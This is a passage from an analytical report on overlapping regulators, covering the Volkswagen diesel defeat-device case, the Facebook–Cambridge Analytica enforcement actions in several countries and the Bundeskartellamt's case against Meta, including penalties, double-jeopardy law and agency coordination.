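The first sign of a problem came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road. Volkswagen employees learned in March 2014 that two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, had emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the laboratory. The researchers had no legal powers or company documents and did not discover the software, but they showed that something was wrong with the laboratory results.

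CARB, in coordination with the EPA, spent well over a year asking Volkswagen why its diesel cars emitted more on the road than in laboratory tests. Its questions grew more specific, and it tested the cars itself. Volkswagen set up a task force, which gave a manager an estimate of the fines the company could face in April 2014. Managers decided to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference.

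The regulators' power to refuse certificates eventually mattered more than their questions. They threatened not to certify the 2016 models, and Volkswagen's managers asked for a briefing on the American situation in July 2015. On 18 August managers approved a script that concealed the defeat device for a meeting with CARB the next day. An employee disobeyed the script and explained that some cars treated their exhaust differently on test rollers. On 3 September a manager formally admitted the defeat device to CARB and the EPA. Both agencies publicly accused Volkswagen on 18 September, in a case covering about 482,000 cars (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*).

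California ran laboratory tests, kept questioning Volkswagen and controlled a second certificate that the company needed. It is impossible to say how far the EPA would have got alone, because the two agencies worked together throughout.

The 3.0-litre engines better illustrate what a second regulator can and cannot do. In January 2015 CARB refused to certify that year's new models until Audi confirmed that they did not share the problem. Audi's staff gave a false presentation on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day. CARB's suspicion was correct, but it had relied on Audi, which had a reason to lie, to settle the question.

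After the September admission, CARB stopped relying on the company's word and added screening tests that went beyond the standard cycle. In a letter of 2 November, it told Volkswagen that it had run these tests on an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg (California Air Resources Board, 2015). The EPA issued its own notice the same day, and Volkswagen publicly denied the accusation. On 19 November, Audi admitted to the EPA that the engines contained three undisclosed control functions, one of which counted as a defeat device. Volkswagen and Audi also told the agencies that the problem went back to model year 2009, whereas CARB's letter had covered only 2014 to 2016, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Statement from CARB on defeat devices on 3-liter VW, Audi diesel engines*. CARB kept asking, and in July 2016 Audi conceded that elements of two of the functions met the definition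 of a defeat device. This concession is the clearest sign that a second regulator obtained something the first had not.

### Why European authorities missed it

Most of the cars with the software were in Europe. German prosecutors later counted 10.7 million vehicles worldwide, 700,000 of them sold in Italy. European law had banned defeat devices since 2007 and required every member state to punish their use.

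More than two dozen European countries could in theory have acted, but the approval system left each model to one of them. A carmaker chose which national authority to apply to, and the other member states had to accept that authority's approval. The chosen authority saw the company's application and the results of a laboratory test, much as the American agencies did. CARB could refuse its own certificate when the company's answers made no sense, but in Europe only the chosen authority had a certificate to refuse.

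The gap between laboratory and road emissions was already known. By 2011 the European Commission's own research centre had tested diesel cars on the road with portable equipment and measured nitrogen oxides well above the limits. Many makes exceeded the limits, and officials tended to blame an unrealistic laboratory test, which probably made a cheating manufacturer harder to spot. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that member states had failed to enforce the ban on defeat devices and that no authority had looked for them before the American announcement. Governments with large car industries also had an economic reason not to look. The committee's criticism extends beyond the approval system, since any member state could have bought the equipment and tested a car.

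### The penalties, 2016 to 2024

After Volkswagen admitted using the software, the authorities had little left to learn about whether it had cheated, so they turned to who had known, whom the company had misled and how much it should pay.

| Date | Authority | Ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | EPA, California and the FTC, with car owners' claims | Clean-air and consumer law, 2.0-litre cars | Up to $14.7 billion |
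| August 2016 | Italian competition and consumer authority | Unfair commercial practices | €5 million |
| December 2016 | US civil settlement | 3.0-litre cars | $1 billion |
| January 2017 | Justice Department, for itself, the EPA and the customs agency | Conspiracy, obstruction, false import statements, civil claims | $4.3 billion |
| June 2018 | Braunschweig public prosecutor, Germany | Negligent supervision | €1 billion |
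| March 2019 | SEC | Misleading bond investors | $48.75 million, in April 2024 |

The first three American outcomes total about $20 billion. Some of the charges applied another law to the same cars. Customs officials, for instance, had a case because each imported engine was labeled as meeting the emissions rules. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, $2.8 billion of the January 2017 sum was a criminal fine and the rest settled civil claims.

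Federal sentencing guidelines gave a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion for Volkswagen's criminal fine. Prosecutors took about 20% off the bottom of that range for cooperation, which left roughly $13.8 billion. They then credited the company with the $11 billion it had already agreed to pay to car owners and into a fund for reducing pollution, which left a fine of $2.8 billion. In 2018 the Justice Department made such restraint a general policy against "piling on" penalties.

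### A preservation notice that prompted deletions

The criminal case also revealed that Volkswagen employees had deleted evidence. After the disclosure of 19 August 2015, lawyers at the American subsidiary drafted a notice ordering staff to keep relevant records. On 27 August and again on 31 August, a company lawyer in Germany told engineers that the notice was coming and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete them. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked people at another company, which had helped create the software, to do the same. The notice took effect in Germany on 1 September.

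On 15 September the same lawyer told a meeting of 30 to 40 employees to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions on the company's system, and then only if "necessary". This was a clear case of defensive opacity, but the overlap between authorities explains little of it. Only two regulators were asking questions at the time, and they were working together. Employees acted to protect Volkswagen and themselves from legal consequences, and a single determined regulator would have given them the same motive. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions to prosecutors, who charged it with obstruction of justice. A preservation demand works best when it reaches everyone at once, before anyone can prepare for it.

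### The securities suit that came three years later

The SEC opened its inquiry on 21 September 2015, the first business day after the EPA's notice. It did not sue until 14 March 2019, more than two years after the Justice Department's settlement. Charles Breyer, the federal judge handling the combined Volkswagen litigation in San Francisco, asked the agency's lawyers in May "what took you so long" and said he was "totally mystified", as Autoblog (2019) reported. He ordered a written explanation.

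In its answer, the SEC (2019) wrote that it had been ready to settle in 2016. That autumn, a Justice Department official had asked Volkswagen for permission to share some of its financial information with the SEC so that all the agencies could join the settlement talks. Volkswagen refused because it saw the securities investigation as different from the others, and the talks went ahead without the SEC. The refusal was lawful. It let the company choose which authorities it negotiated with together, which is similar to forum shopping, and it left the SEC's case open after the others had closed.

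Unlike the other agencies, the SEC had reason to investigate who had prepared the documents that Volkswagen gave to bond investors, and whether those people knew about the emissions problem. In 2017 Volkswagen produced more than 1.6 million pages but left out the spreadsheets listing the employees involved. SEC lawyers learned of the spreadsheets only when a witness mentioned them in London that December, and Volkswagen took another two months to hand them over. From the spreadsheets, the SEC identified a manager who had approved parts of the bond documents. According to the SEC, documents it had held since March 2016 already showed that this manager knew by May 2014 of a possible liability above $20 billion. The SEC needed both sets of documents to connect the manager's knowledge to the bond offering. No court tested the allegation at trial, but the episode shows how regulators with different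 mandates can find different evidence in the same company's files.

The other investigations also slowed the SEC down. The former head of Volkswagen's American business would consider an interview in the United States only if the Justice Department promised not to arrest him. Obtaining that promise took six months, and he then refused anyway, citing the ongoing criminal and civil proceedings. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, took five months to reply that it could not arrange interviews there, and the Justice Department declined to request them under a treaty. The SEC was explaining the delay to an irritated judge, so it had reason to blame others, and some of the delay was its own. Its staff did not learn of the bond sales until about March 2017, although private bondholders had been suing since June 2016. The five-week government shutdown that ended in January 2019 added to the delay.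 Still, the former executive's refusal is direct evidence that parallel proceedings can obstruct each other, which the Cruise case did not offer.

In August 2019 Breyer, still unconvinced, suspended the suit until October and told both sides to try to settle (Shepardson, *U.S. judge urges VW, SEC to resolve civil Dieselgate suit*, 2019). The case lasted until April 2024, when Volkswagen's American finance subsidiary agreed to pay $48.75 million ($34.35 million in gains and $14.4 million in interest), with no civil penalty and without admitting anything. The SEC dropped its claims against the parent company and its former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn (SEC, 2024). The settlement is tiny beside $20 billion, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Final Judgment as to Volkswagen Group of America Finance, LLC* (2024) allowed the SEC to propose distributing the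 money to investors. An earlier $50 million penalty over Volkswagen's loan-backed securities had gone to the US Treasury, as far as the SEC's staff knew.

### When European law forbids a second penalty

Volkswagen argued in Italy that the €5 million fine had become unlawful because Germany had punished it for the same thing. It relied on *ne bis in idem*, the rule in Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights against trying or punishing someone twice for the same acts.

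The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, had set out the modern test on 22 March 2022 in two competition cases. The first concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company. According to the court, Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in 2011 over a system of rebates, and the Belgian competition authority fined it almost €37.4 million in 2012 over the same rebates. A Brussels court later annulled the first fine. The second case concerned the sugar producer Nordzucker. Elvinger Hoss' *CJEU clarifies "non bis in idem" in competition law* (2022) describes how a German competition decision mentioned a telephone call that proved anti-competitive conduct, and the Austrian authority then brought proceedings over the same call.

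A court applying the test has to answer five questions in turn:

1. Are both proceedings criminal in nature? The national label does not settle this. An administrative fine counts if it is meant to punish and is severe enough.
2. Do both concern the same person or company?
3. Do both concern the same facts? The facts must be identical, and similar facts are not enough. It makes no difference that the two laws have different names or protect different interests.
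4. Has one decision become final, after an authority or court examined the merits?
5. If the answer to all four is yes, can the state justify the duplication anyway?

The two cases differ on the fifth question. The Belgian authorities were enforcing different laws, one meant to open up the postal market and the other to protect competition. The Court accepted that a state may pursue both aims if clear rules make the double proceedings predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties are proportionate. In Nordzucker's case the German and Austrian authorities were enforcing the same competition rules, so the Austrian authority could not rely on a separate aim. The outcome depended on whether the German decision had actually punished the call's effects in Austria. A passing reference to the call would not block the Austrian case. LexBlog's *European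 Court of Justice clarifies scope of protection against double jeopardy* (2022) makes the same point about the judgments.

The Court applied this reasoning to Volkswagen on 14 September 2023, in Case C-27/22. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The principle ne bis in idem applies to penalties* (2023) gives the dates. Italy's authority fined Volkswagen on 4 August 2016, and Volkswagen appealed. While the appeal was pending, the Braunschweig prosecutor imposed the €1 billion fine. Volkswagen paid and gave up its right to challenge that fine, so the German decision became final on 13 June 2018. In April 2019 a court in Rome upheld the Italian fine because its legal basis differed from that of the German one, according to IEU Monitoring. Volkswagen then appealed to Italy's Council of State, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

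On the first question, the Court held that a consumer authority's fine counts as criminal if it is meant to punish and is very severe. The second question is straightforward for the parent company, which both countries fined, but harder for Volkswagen's Italian subsidiary, which joined the appeal, because the German decision fined only the parent.

The third question was the most contestable, and the Court left it to the Italian judges. Volkswagen could point out that the German decision covered the software in all 10.7 million cars, including those sold in Italy. The Italian authority could answer that Germany had punished Volkswagen for supervising its engineers poorly, while Italy had punished it for selling cars to Italian customers with misleading "green" advertising. The Rome court had relied on the difference in legal basis, but that difference could not decide the matter.

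The Italian fine came almost two years before the German one but was still under appeal when the German one became final. In answer to the fourth question, the Court held that the final decision prevails even if it came second, regardless of how it became final. Oddly, a company can therefore defeat an earlier fine by continuing to contest it while accepting a later one.

Paying €1 billion just to escape a €5 million fine would make little sense. But a company facing a severe authority and a lenient one could quickly settle with the lenient one and use that decision to contest the other's penalty. This tactic works only if both cases concern identical facts, and authorities can protect their penalties by coordinating. The Court repeated that states may duplicate proceedings if the burden is not excessive, the rules are clear, and the authorities coordinate sufficiently and act within a short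 time of each other. Two authorities that investigate separately may therefore lose one of their penalties. The Court's summary of the facts does not indicate that the Italian authority and the German prosecutor had coordinated.

### Separate sovereigns in the United States

American law does not similarly stop the federal government and a state from punishing the same act. The Fifth Amendment forbids putting a person in jeopardy twice for the same offence, but the courts define an offence as a breach of one sovereign's law, so an act that breaks both federal and state law is two offences. The Supreme Court upheld this rule by seven votes to two in *Gamble v. United States* (2019), after Alabama and the federal government had both prosecuted a man for possessing the same gun. Two states may also prosecute the same act, and a German fine does not prevent an American prosecution.

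Most of Volkswagen's American penalties would have been allowed without this rule. The EPA, the customs agency and the SEC all act for the same sovereign, but the constitutional ban covers only criminal punishment, and courts rarely treat a civil penalty as criminal. The European Court's first test, which considers a penalty's purpose and severity, extends protection to far more regulatory fines.

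The main limits on the American total came from statutes and from officials' own restraint, such as the $11 billion credit. The plea agreement bound only the Justice Department offices that signed it. In 2020 a federal appeals court allowed two counties, in Florida and Utah, to seek their own penalties over software updates Volkswagen had installed in cars already on the road. The judges acknowledged that the resulting liability could be staggering, and left it to Congress to change the law.

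## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica: consumer, securities and privacy cases on the same facts

Volkswagen's largest American cases ended within a year and a half of the EPA's public accusation. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also settled early with two federal agencies after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of its users. But in 2026 authorities in the United States and Canada were still in court with the company over the same data. The delay shows how a large early settlement affects later investigators.

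### How the data left Facebook

In November 2013 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, launched a personality quiz on Facebook called "thisisyourdigitallife". Facebook then let an app collect data about the friends of the people who installed it. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, and through them Kogan collected data from up to 87 million profiles. He sold data to Cambridge Analytica, whose clients later included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In Canada only 272 people installed the app, yet Facebook estimates that the data of more than 600,000 Canadians may have leaked, according to CIPPIC (2026), a legal clinic that intervened in the Canadian case. Many of those Canadians presumably had friends abroad who took the quiz.

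*The Guardian* reported the transfer in December 2015. Facebook removed the quiz and asked Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to confirm that they had deleted the data, but it did not tell the users. None of the authorities that later acted announced a case against Facebook over the *Guardian*'s report, although several already had the power to open one. A 2012 FTC order required regular outside assessments of Facebook's privacy programme. In the report for the two years to February 2017, the assessor found the company's privacy controls effective.

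On 17 March 2018 *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee. Facebook's share price fell, and within weeks regulators in several countries had opened investigations.

### Eight authorities on one timeline

The table counts from both disclosures, because the first gave the authorities a reason to act and the second made them act.

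| Authority | Legal ground | Case opened | Result | Years from December 2015 | Years from March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Information Commissioner | Data protection | May 2017, as a wider inquiry into political data | £500,000, October 2018 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Canadian and British Columbian privacy commissioners | Consent and safeguards | March 2018 | Joint finding of breach, April 2019 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
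| FTC | Breach of the 2012 order, deception | March 2018 | $5 billion, July 2019 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| SEC | Misleading investors | Not public | $100 million, July 2019 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Australian Information Commissioner | Privacy | April 2018 | A$50 million, December 2024 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| District of Columbia | Consumer protection | Suit, December 2018 | Suit revived on appeal, July 2025 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| 46 states and two territories | State claims over the leak | Various | $459.3 million, August 2026 | 10.7 | 8.4 |
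| New Mexico | Consumer protection | Suit, 2021 | $25 billion, October 2026, with an appeal to follow | 10.9 | 8.6 |

Authorities that negotiated a settlement early got results fastest. The British fine came quickly partly because it was small. The conduct predated the GDPR, so the regulator could fine Facebook no more than £500,000. Facebook appealed anyway, and a tribunal ordered the regulator to disclose documents about how it reached its decision. Both sides dropped their appeals in October 2019, and Facebook paid without admitting liability.

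Australia's information commissioner sued Facebook in March 2020 over the data of about 311,000 people. Facebook argued that it did not carry on business in the country, and that preliminary dispute lasted until March 2023. A payment scheme for affected users received A$50 million.

The Canadian finding settled even less. Facebook rejected it, and the federal commissioner, who could not issue binding orders, complained of a "stark contradiction between Facebook's public promises to mend its ways" and its conduct. He went to the Federal Court in 2020 and lost in 2023, as IT World Canada's *Federal court backs Facebook in fight with Canada's privacy commissioner* reported. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's docket in *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, an appeal court ruled on 9 September 2024, and the Supreme Court heard Facebook's challenge on 19 March 2026, eight years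 after Wylie's account appeared. It had not ruled by September 2026.

These delays came from Facebook's legal defences and from the limits on each regulator's powers. Nothing public suggests that any of these authorities waited for another.

### What Facebook told its investors

The SEC's case concentrated on what Facebook knew when it wrote its public filings. According to the SEC complaint, as recorded in NYU SEED, a university database of enforcement cases, Facebook had learned by December 2015 that a researcher had improperly sold data on tens of millions of users. Until mid-March 2018, the company told investors only that "our users' data may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". In *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors* (2019), the SEC objected that the company was presenting misuse as hypothetical when it had already happened.

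The SEC also alleged that Facebook told reporters investigating Cambridge Analytica that it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. According to the Benton Institute's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors*, for more than two years the company had no procedure for assessing the results of its own investigation when it prepared its public filings. This helps explain how the false impression lasted so long. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations (BusinessLIVE, *Facebook to pay $100m fine over Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data*, 2019).

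The SEC questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, under oath in 2019, obtaining testimony that the FTC had chosen not to seek. The transcript became public only in 2022, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. In *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, Kint (2026) writes that it revealed Zuckerberg had deleted a reference to Cambridge Analytica from his prepared remarks for a video in 2017. Kint heads a trade association of online publishers and is a severe critic of Meta, but this fact comes from sworn testimony. The delay limited the transcript's value, since both agencies had settled three years before the public could read it.

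### What the 2012 order made possible

The FTC can seldom fine a first offender, so its $5 billion penalty against Facebook depended on an order that the company had accepted in 2012 without paying a fine. That order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how it protected personal information and to what extent it shared that information with others, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*. The early settlement greatly strengthened the later case, although the same agency brought both.

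To prove a breach, the FTC compared Facebook's promises with its practices across the whole service, and it found problems unrelated to Cambridge Analytica. It alleged that Facebook had misrepresented users' control over facial recognition. It also alleged that the company had collected telephone numbers for account security and then used them for advertising, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Facebook to pay $5 billion for violating 2012 FTC consent order* (2019). Another allegation, more closely related to the leak, was that Facebook had not screened app developers before giving them user data. A securities regulator would have had little reason to investigate these practices.

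The Canadian commissioners instead asked whether users had given meaningful consent at all. A company can fail that test without breaking a promise or misleading an investor. *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, explains that the Supreme Court of Canada must also consider how closely a company has to monitor the third parties that receive its data. Neither American settlement answered that question for other companies.

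### The regulator with the consultancy on its doorstep

Cambridge Analytica had its offices in London, so the British regulator could search them more easily than the American agencies could. Facebook's forensic auditors arrived first, on 19 March 2018, but left at the regulator's request while it applied for a warrant. Its officers searched the building four days later. Parts of Facebook's investigation then stayed on hold at the regulator's direction until the settlement of October 2019, although the regulator had good reason to keep a suspect's business partner away from the evidence.

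In March 2019, lawyers for the District of Columbia wrote in a filing in its suit against Facebook that company employees had raised concerns about Cambridge Analytica's data gathering months before the *Guardian* report. Facebook answered that those concerns were about a separate matter, the copying of public data, and in August it published the internal messages. The two sides still disagree about what the messages prove. The messages became public because a local attorney general had sued while the federal agencies were still investigating in private.

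Canada's privacy commissioner went to court with too little evidence. The judge who ruled against him in 2023 noted that he had not used his power to compel evidence from Facebook. The company had argued from the start that nobody could prove Cambridge Analytica received any Canadian's data, the privacy lawyer David Fraser told National Magazine for its article *A strong signal to social media giants*. The American settlements were little help, because Facebook had admitted nothing in them. The appeal court still ruled for the commissioner, because Facebook could have failed to obtain consent whether or not the data reached Cambridge Analytica.

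### The audit that Facebook kept to itself

After the scandal broke, Zuckerberg promised that Facebook would investigate other apps that had had access to large amounts of user data. Facebook put outside lawyers in charge of the investigation. When the Massachusetts attorney general demanded information from it, the company refused, citing legal privilege. In *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021), the state's highest court accepted that Facebook had prepared much of the material in anticipation of litigation, which normally protects it from disclosure. But the court held that the state had shown a substantial need for the facts in the material, and sent the case back for a judge to separate those facts from the lawyers' opinions.

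Facebook promised the public an investigation and then relied on the prospect of lawsuits to withhold its findings, which is stronger evidence of defensive opacity than anything in the Cruise or Volkswagen cases. The company probably had more reason to withhold them because federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs were all pursuing it when the audit began. Still, a single serious lawsuit could have justified the same claim of privilege.

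An internal report on the audit became public through private litigation about five years after the scandal. According to Kint, it showed that tens of thousands of developers linked to countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had been able to access user data. In September 2026 a former employee told a New Mexico jury that pressure to finish and executives' anger about the cost had weakened the investigation, according to Law360's *Post-Cambridge Analytica Investigation Unserious, Jury Told*. The judge in that case found that Facebook had notified users about only two apps out of thousands. The FTC and the SEC had closed their cases before any of this became public.

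Other evidence was harder to recover. Kint writes that a Delaware judge penalised Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's former chief operating officer, for erasing personal-account messages that were probably relevant to a shareholder suit. A federal judge in California penalised Facebook and its law firm for what he called a "sustained, concerted, bad-faith effort" to obstruct users who were suing the company. Facebook settled the users' claims for $725 million. Private plaintiffs could compel the release of documents only because they kept litigating after the regulators had stopped.

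### Whether the FTC gave up too much

The FTC approved the 2019 settlement by three votes to two. In return for the money and new restrictions, it gave up any claim that Facebook, its officers or its directors had broken the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, as well as the other consumer protection claims it knew of by that date.

In a dissent published by the privacy group EPIC (2019), Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the release gave Facebook "a legal shield of unusual breadth". He objected that the public could not tell which violations the FTC had forgiven, because the agency had not described them all, and he called the immunity for officers and directors a "giveaway". He also doubted that the penalty was large enough, noting that in 2012 the FTC had made Google pay more than five times its unjust gains. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, thought the agency should have gone to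 court. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the fine leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine*, so investors had apparently feared worse.

The majority defended the settlement mainly by pointing to its new controls. Its statement (FTC, 2019) describes an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. Shareholders could remove a member for good-faith work on the committee only with two-thirds of the votes, more than Zuckerberg controlled. Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers also had to send the FTC separate certifications every quarter. The majority argued that a court would not have given the agency such freedom to reorganise the company. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a trial, but it does not explain why officers needed a release for past conduct.

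James Kohm, an FTC enforcement official, was asked why the agency had not questioned Zuckerberg under oath. He indicated that the FTC had won a bigger fine and stronger safeguards for the public by not insisting on it. Sworn testimony would have exposed Zuckerberg to further litigation, according to PubKGroup's summary of an article by the journalist David Dayen. If that account is right, the risk of other lawsuits made Facebook willing to pay the FTC more to avoid testimony that other authorities could have used. Chopra said he was frustrated that the agency had stopped before it really knew what was going on.

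Shareholders sued Facebook's directors in Delaware, partly for allegedly agreeing to overpay the FTC to protect Zuckerberg. The directors settled for $190 million after the first day of trial in July 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

Legally, the release bound only the federal government. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Chopra told state attorneys general in December 2019 that "the ball really is in your court". At the time, 45 states were examining Facebook over competition or data protection. The state suits that followed took years, but the FTC's release was not a defence to any of them. The District of Columbia lost in 2023 because the trial judge thought Facebook had disclosed enough to its users. According to Kint, an appeal court revived that case in 2025, along with the attempt to hold Zuckerberg personally responsible. The settlement probably still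 weakened the later cases, because the FTC stopped gathering evidence and Facebook admitted nothing, though it is impossible to know how much a longer federal investigation would have found.

The FTC proposed stricter terms for the settlement in 2023. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that only his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

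### The states that settled and the state that refused

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay most American states at least $12 billion, and possibly as much as $17.1 billion, over claims that its services had harmed children (Gathright, 2026, *D.C. Could Receive Up to $130 Million From Meta*). Under a separate Cambridge Analytica settlement in the same agreement, Meta would pay 46 states and two territories $459.3 million, an average of less than $10 million each. In exchange, they would release it from all claims over the scandal, including future claims based on facts not yet known. The agreement still needed court approval at the end of August (Geist, 2026, *Big Money, Bigger Design Changes*). The District of Columbia joined the child-safety settlement, but it is unclear whether its own Cambridge Analytica suit ended with it.

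Two weeks after the agreement, New Mexico opened its trial. It was the only state still pursuing Facebook over the leak, according to *Nearly a decade after the Cambridge Analytica scandal* (Schuettler, 2026). On 25 September the jury found that Meta had wilfully misled consumers in 26 statements, some of them about the app audit. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew ordered the company to pay $25 billion. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that he found Facebook had continued to make promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them. The judge also quoted an email about a privacy change in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to alter their settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

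New Mexico's award is 54 times the combined sum that the 48 other jurisdictions accepted, but the two amounts do not cover the same claims. The 26 statements date from 2010 to 2021, and some concern hate speech and misinformation, which the Cambridge Analytica release does not obviously cover. The jury found 43.9 million violations in a state of about two million people because the count reflected how many people each statement was likely to reach, as The Dispute Index's *Meta disputes New Mexico's $25 billion Facebook penalty* (2026) explains. At the legal maximum of $5,000 each, the total came to nearly $219.5 billion, and the judge cut it to about $570 per violation.

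Meta plans to appeal, arguing that the penalty is unconstitutionally excessive and that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or suffered harm. It had asked the judge to award no more than $3.45 billion, more than seven times what the 48 jurisdictions settled for. Its lawyers also told the jury that the evidence was out of date and that five years of searching had turned up only one other data breach, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

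The New Mexico case gives some support to both sides of the FTC's 2019 vote. As the dissenters might have hoped, a trial brought out internal facts and produced a far larger penalty, although under a state law that allows a separate fine for every violation. But the case took more than five years, and the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to last another three or four. The FTC had its money and new controls in place long before then. The states that settled in August 2026 had less reason to hurry, because they had already waited eight years and New Mexico's trial was two weeks away. They could have waited for the evidence before giving up claims based on unknown facts, though they might then have lost a child-safety agreement worth many times more to them.

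## Antitrust: Meta's data in Germany, and cartel confessions in several countries

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, challenged Facebook's deliberate collection of data, while other authorities pursued the company over leaked data. The Bundeskartellamt argued that Facebook had abused its market power by imposing terms that conflicted with the GDPR. Because it does not enforce privacy law, the courts had to decide whether one regulator may find a breach of a law that others enforce.

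### A competition case built on privacy law

The case was under way by 2016, when the German consumer federation vzbv became involved. At the time, anyone who signed up to Facebook had to let the company collect data about them from its other services, such as Instagram, and from outside websites and apps that used Facebook's software tools. Facebook then linked this data to the person's account, which could therefore include a record of their visit to a health website or a dating app.

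On 6 February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt prohibited these terms for private users in Germany. Facebook could combine the data only with a user's consent, and consent did not count if people had to give it to use the network. German law forbids a dominant firm to abuse its position. The authority concluded that Facebook dominated the German market for social networks and that its terms were an abuse, because users had no real choice and nothing in the GDPR justified such extensive processing. It did not impose a fine.

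The Bundeskartellamt contributed a legal argument more than new facts, since Facebook's own terms and data policies described the practice. In October and November 2018, it contacted Germany's federal privacy commissioner, the Hamburg commissioner and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for Facebook under the GDPR. They confirmed that they were not investigating similar facts, and none of them objected to the competition case.

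### The duty to consult

Facebook, now Meta, sued five days after the decision. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, lifted the suspension in June 2020. In March 2021 the Düsseldorf court paused the case and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a competition authority could rule on the GDPR, particularly while the lead privacy authority, Ireland's, was investigating the same terms. Germany and Ireland could have interpreted the same law differently, which having a lead authority is supposed to prevent.

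In Case C-252/21, decided on 4 July 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) held that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of dominance. The Court reasoned that personal data had become important to competition between digital firms, and that a privacy breach could be a "vital clue" to whether a dominant firm was competing by normal means. The competition authority does not replace the privacy regulators, because it notes the breach only to decide its own case.

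No EU law set out how competition and privacy regulators should work together, so the Court derived a procedure from the EU treaties' general duty of "sincere cooperation". A competition authority must first check whether a privacy regulator or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, although it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law. It must consult the privacy regulators if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, if they are investigating the conduct, or if nobody is investigating and it suspects a breach of privacy law. The privacy regulators must reply within a reasonable time and may ask it to wait for their decision. If they do not reply or do not object, the competition authority may continue.

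A privacy regulator cannot block the competition case by staying silent, but because the Court did not say how long a reasonable time is, a company can still argue that the competition authority moved too soon. The Court thought the Bundeskartellamt had probably met its duty to cooperate with its inquiries in 2018, and left the Düsseldorf court to check.

The procedure makes contradictory rulings less likely, but it also makes the second regulator less independent. If the Irish authority had already approved Facebook's terms, the Bundeskartellamt could not have treated them as a breach of the GDPR, even if it thought the Irish authority had missed something. The Court did not, in turn, require privacy regulators to follow a competition authority's reading of the GDPR.

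The overlap between regulators caused some of the delay. The Düsseldorf court waited more than two years for an answer, and it asked its first question only because the Bundeskartellamt had applied another regulator's law. The wait had some benefit, because the Court also answered questions about privacy law. It held that linking visits to health or dating sites to someone's account can count as processing sensitive data, which the GDPR generally forbids without explicit consent. A commentary, *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), describes this part of the judgment as less innovative but helpful as a restatement of existing law.

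### How the German case ended

Meta and the Bundeskartellamt negotiated while the case was in court. In 2023 Meta introduced an "accounts centre" where users could decide whether to link Facebook with Instagram. It later added settings for data from outside websites and apps, and prominent notices for people who had agreed to the old terms. Meta can still combine data for security purposes, but only for a limited time.

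In October 2024 the Bundeskartellamt closed the case and Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 decision final. Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) presents the outcome as a success but does not certify that Meta complies with every other law. The authority said it could close the case partly because other regulators now had suitable powers. The European Commission could act under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The Act's restrictions on combining data across services drew on the German case. Privacy authorities could still examine whether users' consent was free. By then Meta was offering users a choice between paying and accepting personalised advertising, and the Commission had already told the company that this model probably broke the Act.

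The dispute during the five years and eight months between the order and its closure was mostly about law, because the conduct was publicly visible. The Commission's separate competition inquiry into Facebook's data has been a dispute about evidence. In 2020 the Commission demanded internal documents that contained certain search terms, and Meta challenged the demands in court. The EU's General Court upheld them, and in early 2026 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended dismissing Meta's appeals, according to SCL's *Advocate General proposes appeal in abuse of dominance case should be dismissed* (2026). The Court of Justice had not yet given judgment at that point (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026).

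### Why cartel members confess

Competition authorities have fewer documents to work from in a cartel case. A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, and its members take care to leave few records. Most authorities therefore offer leniency, under which the first member to confess and hand over evidence escapes the fine and later applicants may get a reduction. The offer is meant to make cartel members distrust each other, because any of them could confess first and leave the others facing the full penalty.

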